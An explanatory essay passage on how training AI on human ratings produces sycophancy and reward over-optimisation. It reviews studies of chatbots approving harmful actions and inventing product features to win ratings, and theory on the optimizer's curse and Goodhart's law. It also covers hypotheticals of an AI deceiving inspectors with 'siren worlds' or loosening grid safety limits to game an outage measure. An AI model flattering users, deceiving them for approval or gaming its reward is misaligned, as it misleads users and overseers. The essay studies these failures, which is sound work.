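Sycophancy was not limited to one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models approved of things users said they had done or were considering. It used 3,027 requests for general advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong.

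In one post, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to a park without bins are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the person had done nothing wrong, praised their intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the forum cases and approved of 47% of the harmful actions. Human advisers approved in 39% of the general requests, and the paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher. Its charts suggest this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The paper's overall figure, that AI approved 49% more often than people, also seems to be in percentage points.

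These rates leave out answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the general requests, the typical model's rate is based on only 885 of the 3,027 answers, though the researchers found the same pattern when they included the rest. In the forum test, the models could answer only that the person posting was or was not in the wrong (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so a model that guessed at random would also have approved about half the time. Adding posts where the forum had sided with the person posting would show whether the models lean towards the user or are just poor at predicting the forum's verdicts. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

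The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (the preprint had reported two of them, with 1,604 people). In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how participants who received approval differed from those who received disapproval:

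| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to ask the same adviser again. The replies affected their judgment about as much whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. Participants described the chatbot as objective or fair about as often when it approved of them as when it did not, so they may not have recognised the flattery they needed to allow for.

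In the imagined conflicts, the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, which provides a benchmark. By that standard, people rated the worse advice higher. The forum's verdict may reflect its members' norms, but the researchers found similar results when they compared the models with other people's judgments.

The real conflicts had no such benchmark. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user said. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot gave them the worse advice. There was no neutral version because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more certain and how much from disapproval making them less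 certain. The researchers measured what people intended to do, so it is unknown how many apologised or whether apologising helped.

### How a small preference grows in training

A rating that is 9% higher may seem too small a difference to matter. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), a mathematical analysis shows how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. It concerns factual questions on which the user has revealed a mistaken belief. The model could already give many different answers, and training changes how likely each one is:

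new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here r is the answer's score from the reward model, and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training and corrects it the other 70%. If raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, the reward model will score agreement about 0.41 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If they prefer it only 40% of the time, agreement will score 0.41 points lower. The share of answers that agree with the mistake then becomes:

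| Strength of training (β) | Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Raters prefer agreement 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

So a mild preference among raters can produce a model that nearly always agrees with the mistake. This happens only if the model sometimes agreed with it before training, because otherwise there would be no such answers for training to make more common.

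Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with a correction and still have a lower average score. For example, a model might have ten possible agreeing answers, each compared with the same correction. Raters choose each of nine answers over the correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth only 1% of the time because it is absurd. The average score for agreement is then 0.28 points below the correction's. Very gentle training would make this model agree less, but stronger training would make it agree more, because it would favour the nine answers that score slightly better than the correction.

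Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the AI's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also selected the highest-scoring answer from sets of different sizes. With larger sets, the selected answer was more likely to agree with the mistake on the questions where agreement had the higher average score, and less likely to on the rest.

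One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with the 60% preference, a penalty of 0.41 points would cancel the advantage. The researchers prove that a penalty of the right size prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible, but they did not test the penalty on a model. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

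Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this as an untested conjecture. If it is correct, users' clicks are a riskier source of training data than hired raters' choices.

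### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice and feel better as a result. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial, in which 2,302 UK residents each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

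By then, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same. The share was slightly higher among people whose chatbot had information about them (77.7%, compared with 73.6%). Even when an AI model that read the conversations judged that the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, over 60% said they had followed it.

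The researchers combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, as might be expected after 20 minutes of thinking about a problem. Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no sign that personal advice had helped more than casual conversation.

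Without the control group, the results would have looked much better for the chatbot. People who followed its personal advice had larger gains in well-being than those who didn't, and they rated the advice about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. But the same was true of people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later, whatever the advice is. A company that surveyed only users who had followed its chatbot's advice could easily credit the chatbot with improvements that would have happened anyway.

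The trial does not show that the advice was useless. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group that went without one. A general well-being score could also miss a benefit that takes longer than three weeks to appear. Someone who sees a doctor on the chatbot's advice and learns early that she has an illness may feel worse at the follow-up but be much better off in five years.

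The trial also does not show that personal advice from AI is safe. The researchers screened every message and replaced those that looked harmful, and they estimate that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one. The trial tested one short conversation in the general population, so it is weak evidence about months of daily use or people in a crisis. It used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, almost a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The figures for following advice are self-reported, and some participants may have said they followed it because they thought they should have.

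### An assistant that was always wrong

People could protect themselves from bad advice by learning which advisers to ignore. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for one of the two answers. After each conversation, the students could change their answer.

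The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth conversation, where it could be arguing for either answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others, in a separate experiment, did not:

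| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback on the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback learned to distrust the assistant that misled them. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded people in almost half the cases. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive without feedback, so this result does not show that people prefer bad advisers.

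The questions were so hard that participants had little chance of noticing the assistant's errors. In an earlier test, students got 47% of them right, slightly below the score expected from guessing. When the assistant contradicted participants, they therefore had little reason to think the mistake was the assistant's rather than their own. People would probably do better with an assistant that made mistakes about things they knew well.

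Participants generally trusted the assistant until they saw evidence against it. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, though the researchers did not vary it deliberately.

An assistant that is always wrong is unrealistic, and a logic question is unlike a family quarrel, but the quarrel provides much poorer feedback. If the woman takes the chatbot's advice and waits for an apology that never comes, she might conclude that her sister is stubborn, and she won't find out what would have happened if she had apologised first.

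### Rating the advice after seeing what happens

One way to improve the ratings is to show people the consequences of advice before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this a hindsight rating. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical, so the researchers simulate them:

1. A chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products.
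2. The customer buys one of them or decides not to buy anything.
3. A second AI model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer finds out whether her new television has the resolution she wanted.
4. She then rates the chatbot's service.

In the main experiments, the customers and raters were simulated too. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, decided what to buy, predicted the outcome and rated the chatbot. The chatbots were smaller models.

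Each product had a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all of this information, but the customer had to rely on what the chatbot told her about the features. The researchers defined the true utility of her decision, their benchmark for its actual value, as follows:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature she needs
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, if she buys a suitable one.

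If two of the three televisions have the resolution the customer needs, at $800 and $1,000, buying the more expensive one gives her a utility of 0.8. If none of them has it, her best choice is to buy nothing, which gives her a utility of 0. If a chatbot falsely tells her that one is suitable and she buys it, her utility falls to −1, but she leaves the conversation believing she has found what she wanted.

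Ordinary RLHF, based on ratings given straight after the conversation, rewarded this kind of error. As training continued, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true utility fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight ratings correctly told her that none of the televisions had it. Under training with hindsight ratings, utility and satisfaction rose together. The gap between utility and satisfaction was smallest when customers learned everything about the products before rating, but even limited information about the outcome made average utility positive.

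Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. The chatbot trained with hindsight on shopping alone also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while ordinary RLHF lowered scores on those tests. In an online study with people, hindsight training improved both the true utility of their decisions and their satisfaction. The human study is important support for the simulated results, because a simulated customer may be easier to fool than a person, or disappointed by different things.

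In the earlier formula for an estimate, the chatbot's advice is part of s, what the evaluator sees, and it also changes b, her beliefs. A chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by making the future look better than it will be. With hindsight, s also includes the outcome. The simulator's predictions may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot can't make them more favourable by misleading the customer if the simulator isn't given the conversation.

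That removes a reason to deceive people, but the chatbot will still learn to give bad advice if the simulator keeps making the same mistake. This was unlikely in the shopping experiment because a table listed every feature of every product, but no such table exists for a family quarrel. If the simulator wrongly predicted that people usually apologise when someone refuses to speak to them, the woman would see an imaginary reconciliation and rate the chatbot's bad advice highly.

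## What the cases share, and what selection does to the error

In all seven cases, people judged an outcome by a substitute for it. A woman who rates a chatbot's advice after seeing an imaginary reconciliation is in much the same position as someone who ranks worlds by their pictures.

| What people judged | Representation | Main source of error | Benchmark | Who could gain from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
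| Possible worlds | A few pictures or descriptions | The pictures leave out a terrible harm | The person's own values, known by assumption | An AI that earns reward for high rankings |
| Life with an illness or disability | A few lines about symptoms | Readers forget that people adapt | Patients' moods and their ratings of their own health | Nobody by design |
| Places and people | Photographs and profiles | Missing features, flattering pictures, too much attention to what stands out | Ratings on site, enjoyment of a date, later happiness | Sellers and hosts |
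| Purchases | Price displays, labels, comparisons | Late fees, features that are hard to judge alone | Choices at full prices, later satisfaction, blind tastings | Sellers |
| Teaching and AI tools | The experience of a lecture or a task | People can't see how the alternative would have gone | Test results, later grades, measured time | Highly rated teachers, makers of tools |
| AI answers | Arguments, programs and logs, seen briefly | Mistakes that are hidden or hard to find | Known correct answers | Developers whose products seem better than they are |
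| AI advice | The advice, before its consequences | The wish to be right, unknown consequences | A forum's verdict, the quality of later decisions, well-being | Developers whose users come back |

The errors have no common unit, so their sizes can't be compared across cases. The benchmarks also differ in quality. A measured time or a known correct answer is hard to dispute, but a forum's judgment of a quarrel can be wrong.

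The last column matters because people who gain from an error have a reason to make it larger. A landlord can learn which photographs bring in tenants, whereas nobody wrote the descriptions of illnesses to mislead readers. Choosing the option with the highest estimate also makes errors more important, even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a woman is choosing one of 100 holiday cabins from their photographs. The cabins' actual values to her follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her estimate of each cabin is its actual value plus random noise, which also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She is as likely to underrate any particular cabin as to overrate it. She books the cabin with the highest estimate.

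The variance of her estimates is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which makes her highest estimate about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. When the averages are 0, the actual value she should expect is

expected value = estimate × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

The two variances are equal here, so the cabin is worth about half of 3.5, or 1.8. It ranked first partly because it is good and partly because its photographs happened to make it look better than it is.

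Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It does not depend on the normal distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the option that is actually best. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's estimate equals its actual value on average, and the chosen option can't be worth more than the best one. So on average people get at most what they expected.

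In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth 0 and the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options' actual values differ. If they are one point apart, it averages 0.54 and people pick the best option 73% of the time. At three points apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

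Searching more widely makes the woman's disappointment larger, but it also gets her a better cabin:

| Cabins compared | Highest estimate | Actual value of the chosen cabin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

With 100 cabins, she does much better than if she chose at random, which would give her 0 on average, but worse than the 2.5 she would get if she could see the actual values.

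Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In this example, the woman would halve all her estimates. She would no longer be disappointed on average, but she would book the same cabin, because halving them doesn't change their order. The adjustment changes her choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose she estimates 3 for a cabin with a single blurry photograph, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and 2 for a cabin with a long video tour, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The adjusted estimates are 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so she should book the cabin with the video.

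### Effort spent on appearances

So far, the way the woman chose has not affected the cabins themselves. But owners who know that guests choose from photographs may change how they spend their time. Suppose an owner has ten hours to prepare a cabin. An hour of repairs adds 1 point to its actual value and 1 point to guests' estimates. An hour of staging, such as arranging cushions and lighting for the photographs, adds 2 points to the estimates and nothing to the actual value.

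| How the owner spends ten hours | Guests' estimate | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| All on repairs | 10 | 10 |
| Half on each | 15 | 5 |
| All on staging | 20 | 0 |

If guests book the cabin with the highest estimate, owners competing for them will stop doing repairs. Guests would be better off booking at random among owners who split their time evenly.

Data from before the competition would not have revealed the danger. Suppose owners used to split their time evenly, but some spent four hours in total and others forty. Every cabin's actual value would have been exactly a third of its estimate, so the two would have been perfectly correlated. That correlation would have disappeared as soon as owners put all their time into staging.

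This is an example of Goodhart's law, which people usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 work by Keith Hoskin.

The law overstates the harm some targets do. Suppose that after four hours, each further hour of staging adds only half a point to guests' estimates. The owner will then stage for four hours and spend the other six on repairs, so the cabin is worth 6 points, more than with an even split. The harm a target does therefore depends partly on whether people can keep raising the estimate with little effort and without improving anything.

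Gao and colleagues use a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail as a target:

- Regressional: selection picks up noise along with value, as in the optimizer's curse.
- Causal: people increase something that usually accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but making an answer longer need not make it more informative.
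- Extremal: the search reaches options unlike those on which the measure worked.
- Adversarial: someone manipulates the measure, as an owner does by staging photographs to hide a leaking roof.

### One terrible option in 10,000

A wide search can also do harm when nobody is staging anything. Suppose one cabin in 10,000 overlooks a brilliant turquoise lake that gets its colour from toxic waste. Staying there is worth −100, but the view is so beautiful that the woman's estimate is 10, higher than for any other cabin. The rest are as before. The chance that at least one toxic cabin appears among n cabins is

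1 − 0.9999ⁿ

and whenever one appears, she books it.

| Cabins compared | Chance of meeting a toxic cabin | Average actual value of her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −62 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | −100 |

She does best by comparing about 30 cabins, which gives her 1.1 on average. With fewer, she misses good cabins, and with more, the growing risk of a toxic one outweighs the improvement.

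Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument about possible worlds. He imagines an evil AI that designs future worlds for people to inspect and can bring about only those they approve. It would design a siren world, which seems irresistible to inspectors and hides immense suffering where they will never find it. Inspectors could ask questions and follow up anything suspicious, but their methods would be far simpler than an entire world, so the AI could prepare for them. Armstrong then argues that even without the AI, a search of all possible worlds for the one that best passes inspection could find a siren world, because such worlds are possible whether or not anyone designs them.

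Siren worlds may be far rarer than good worlds, since a siren world needs both what makes it bad and the means to conceal it. Armstrong responds to this point with marketing worlds, which hide no particular evil but do everything possible to impress the inspector. People in a truly good world don't spend their days proving to a hypothetical observer that they are happy. If one superintelligence looks after happy, free people and another controls lifelike puppets that can act out any feeling, the one with the puppets has the advantage in competing for the highest inspection score.

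A commenter on Armstrong's argument pointed out that the world that seems best isn't necessarily worse than average, even if it isn't the best. If seeming good and being good were unrelated among the worlds that pass some basic test, choosing the best-looking one would be no worse than choosing one of them at random. Armstrong replied that what matters is whether the search includes any siren or marketing worlds. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, a search of 10¹⁰¹ random worlds will probably contain about ten acceptable worlds and almost certainly no siren or marketing worlds.

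Another participant suggested why a world might seem better without being better. Among ordinary worlds, those that seem better usually are. As a world approaches perfection, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a bias in the inspector's judgment stays about as easy, so further gains in how good the world seems tend to come from the bias. The participant conceded that the best-looking world might still be very good.

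The commenter was right that the argument needs a further assumption. In the first cabin example, choosing the highest estimate helped however large the search was. It became disastrous only when the example included a terrible option that was certain to get the highest estimate. Armstrong gives good reasons to expect such options among all possible worlds, but nobody knows how common they are, so nobody can calculate how large a search is safe. The danger is negligible for someone comparing three job offers.

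### Where an estimate fails

The toxic cabins raise the average error of the woman's estimates only slightly, from 0.80 points to 0.81. If she tested her judgment by visiting 300 random cabins, there would be only a 3% chance that any of them was toxic. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a language model has three possible outputs and the least acceptable one gets the highest reward. Before training, the model produces that output only 2% of the time, and the reward still correlates with acceptability, but strong training makes the bad output common.

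Wentworth, whose thought experiment about ranked worlds appeared earlier, argues in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that estimates can safely be a little wrong as long as they are approximately right for every option. If no estimate is off by more than 0.1 points, the option with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 points worse than the best one, however many options are considered. This is because its estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and each of the two can be off by at most 0.1. Selection becomes dangerous when the estimates for some options that look good are badly wrong. Wentworth adds that larger errors matter less for options that are bad and also look bad, since nobody will choose them.

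The other speaker objects that ordinary targets fail even without strange edge cases. At twenty he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, so he read lighter books and got little of what he wanted from reading. This is a fair objection to looking only for rare disasters, but it is compatible with Wentworth's condition, because page count was already a poor guide to the value of many ordinary books and so was never approximately right everywhere.

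He also wonders whether an AI that learned what happiness is from a trillion varied examples could still make a horrifying mistake. Wentworth thinks an AI could probably learn a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples. But he expects that an AI trained hard on human ratings would pursue the ratings themselves, because they determine its reward even when they differ from happiness. His argument therefore depends on how the AI is rewarded as well as on what it knows.

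### Over-optimisation of reward models

AI developers face this problem in RLHF, which trains a system to earn high scores from a reward model. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising but the quality it is supposed to predict stops improving or gets worse. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues varied how far a model could depart from its original behaviour while it learned to write summaries. As they loosened the limit, the reward model's scores rose, but human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

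In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human ratings to measure the effect precisely was too expensive. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the gold model scored higher, then used the smaller models' scores to select answers or to train a model to write them. They checked the results with the gold model. One selection method was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the smaller model.

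They measured how far selection had moved a model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which is 0 when the probabilities of its answers have not changed. For best-of-n,

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 0.19 for the better of two answers and 3.6 for the best of 100. The gold score then changed by

α√K − βK

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain is largest when √K = α/(2β), and at four times that K it has vanished completely. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions for values up to 60,000. Training by reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a different formula. Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

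The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall, because with normal noise a higher estimate always means a higher expected value, as in the first cabin example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, where training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the formulas may not hold for systems that are.

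These experiments also don't measure errors in the ratings themselves, which most of the earlier cases were about. They only compare a reward model with the ratings it was supposed to predict. Even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would have rewarded the robot hand.

Later work found over-optimisation in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Greater scale has had mixed effects. The review of evidence in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that larger reward models lead to higher gold scores, but it also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified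 reward and end up with worse actual results than less capable ones.

### Accurate judges that train worse writers

If harm depends on where a judge fails, the more accurate of two judges could be the worse one to train on. Several papers from 2024 and 2025 found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to the results of training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied this with AI judges that compared short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and others chose immediately. The benchmark was a larger gold judge trained on Reddit votes.

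The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writing models trained on the verdicts of the judges that answered at once reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. One model trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By the same point in training, a model that used an untrained version of that judge had reached 542, even though the untrained version agreed with the gold judge only 60% of the time, compared with 83% for the trained version.

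The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse. The gold judge is itself a learned model that matched the Reddit votes only 79% of the time, and a limited repetition with a different judge was inconclusive overall. But the experiment is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to decide which judge to train on.

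Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a way to predict the result before training, using items that several people have rated. For gentle selection, they show that the change in human ratings is approximately

A√K + BK

A depends on how closely the score follows human ratings overall, and B depends largely on how good the items with extreme scores are. Suppose two scores both have A = 1, but B is 0 for one and −2 for the other. At K = 0.01 their gains are 0.10 and 0.08, which are hard to tell apart. At K = 0.10 the gains are 0.32 and 0.12. On held-out ratings of summaries, translations and stories, predictions were more accurate with A and B than with A alone.

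The method works only for very weak selection. Choi and colleagues checked it up to K = 0.10, and even picking the better of two answers gives a larger K under Gao and colleagues' formula. A developer can therefore use the method to detect that gains are levelling off, but not to predict a collapse under strong training.

### How much selection the data can support

More human comparisons make a reward model safer to select by, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

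√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about ln M, further selection brings no more real gain and risks over-optimisation. They compare the problem to choosing among independent normal draws by noisy preferences, which is nearly the situation of the woman choosing a cabin.

They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per question. The square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gains when the comparisons contained no noise, and slightly less when noise reversed about a third of the choices. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. The noise was random, so the experiment did not test the effect of a mistake that all the raters share.

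Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent pursuing a fixed measure will do worse than an agent behaving at random, unless the measure contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In one of their examples, an AI runs a power grid's software and has to keep the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be too incompetent to do this.

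They also prove that an agent can do better than acting randomly by optimising even a measure that carries little information, provided it optimises gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The woman's choice of cabin, where she does best by comparing about 30, is a simple case.

The main proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups themselves must still be independent. Human values don't meet this condition, because someone who objects to one massacre will object to others she has never heard of. An AI can learn this from far fewer examples than the proof would require. The theorem therefore shows how a very capable agent could cause disaster by optimizing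 a useful measure, but it doesn't show that optimizing the measures developers use now would do so.

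## What could serve as the target instead

The argument against using people's estimates as a target has five steps:

1. A target is useful only if pursuing it brings about outcomes with high actual value.
2. People's estimates differ from actual value, sometimes by a lot.
3. Selecting for high estimates favours options that people overrate, and anyone who gains from the overrating has a reason to increase it.
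4. Strong selection for high estimates can therefore bring about outcomes with low actual value while the estimates keep rising.
5. So something other than people's estimates should be the target.

All seven cases support the second step. The third does little harm when the search is small, as it was for the woman comparing about 30 cabins. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weakest, because it assumes that something better is available. People also have to rely on someone's judgement to learn about the alternatives. A university that replaces student ratings with exam results still relies on the judgement of whoever decided what the exam should cover. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that even a biopsy result, which looks like a physical fact, is often a pathologist's opinion of a sample.

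An alternative target can be better than people's first estimates even though it still depends on judgement, because some judgements are safer to rely on than others. In METR's trial, someone had to decide that working time was worth measuring, but after that, developers' optimism could not change the number of hours. Students' ratings, by contrast, require a new judgement of every professor, and each professor can try to influence it. Judges also differ in how much they see.

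### Informed preferences

Informed preferences seem a natural alternative because they correct a person's mistakes without replacing her values with someone else's. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it contains poison. He also stops wanting to see another man hanged when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Information can create desires too. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it.

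Philosophers disagree about how much information a preference needs. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that something is good if a person would still desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that this means repeatedly and vividly calling to mind all the available facts that could affect the desire. James Griffin required less in 1986, defining an informed desire as one that a person forms by appreciating the nature of what she desires.

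Peter Railton's version, also from 1986, adds a step by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Other philosophers call this advising self the ideal adviser. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains the reason for the added step with the example of an uneducated labourer. If the labourer knew everything relevant to his life, he would understand mathematics and enjoy proving theorems. He might then want to spend the evening on a difficult proof, but this has little to do with what would be good for him as he is.

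David Enoch objected in 2005 that people who think desires make things good have no reason to prefer informed desires. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, Enoch argued, improving someone's desires makes sense only if those desires are supposed to track something that is already good.

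Sobel answers with a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester might have her clean her palate between flavours, change the order and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, or to think that one flavour is best independently of anyone's liking it. This seems a good answer, because a person who has a false idea of something doesn't yet have a desire about the real thing.

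### Whether there is one informed standpoint

The ice cream test works because the same person can taste all the flavours, but whole lives are harder to compare. Sobel defends the reason for consulting informed desires, but he had already argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of the debate, distinguishes two ways an adviser might become fully informed. She could live every possible life in turn, keeping her memories of the earlier ones. But someone who remembers a career in a large city can't experience village life as a person who never left the village would. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then remember many verdicts, each formed by a person with different tastes,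 and would still need a way to choose between them.

Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995, and Norlin (1995) summarises it in a review. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing liquorice ice cream over peach, because it means developing some sensibilities or suppressing them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. L. A. Paul's question about becoming a parent raises the same difficulty for someone who has to choose before having the experience.

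Rosati also doubted that a person would care what her adviser wanted. A woman who lacks empathy may not be moved by an empathetic adviser. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

Velleman's objection would apply even to a single choice. The same facts can be represented in words, pictures or scientific theories, and each may produce a different desire. Someone who pictures a bird soaked in oil may want to pay more for nets than someone who has only read the number of birds. Telling people to represent the facts vividly doesn't settle which representation to use.

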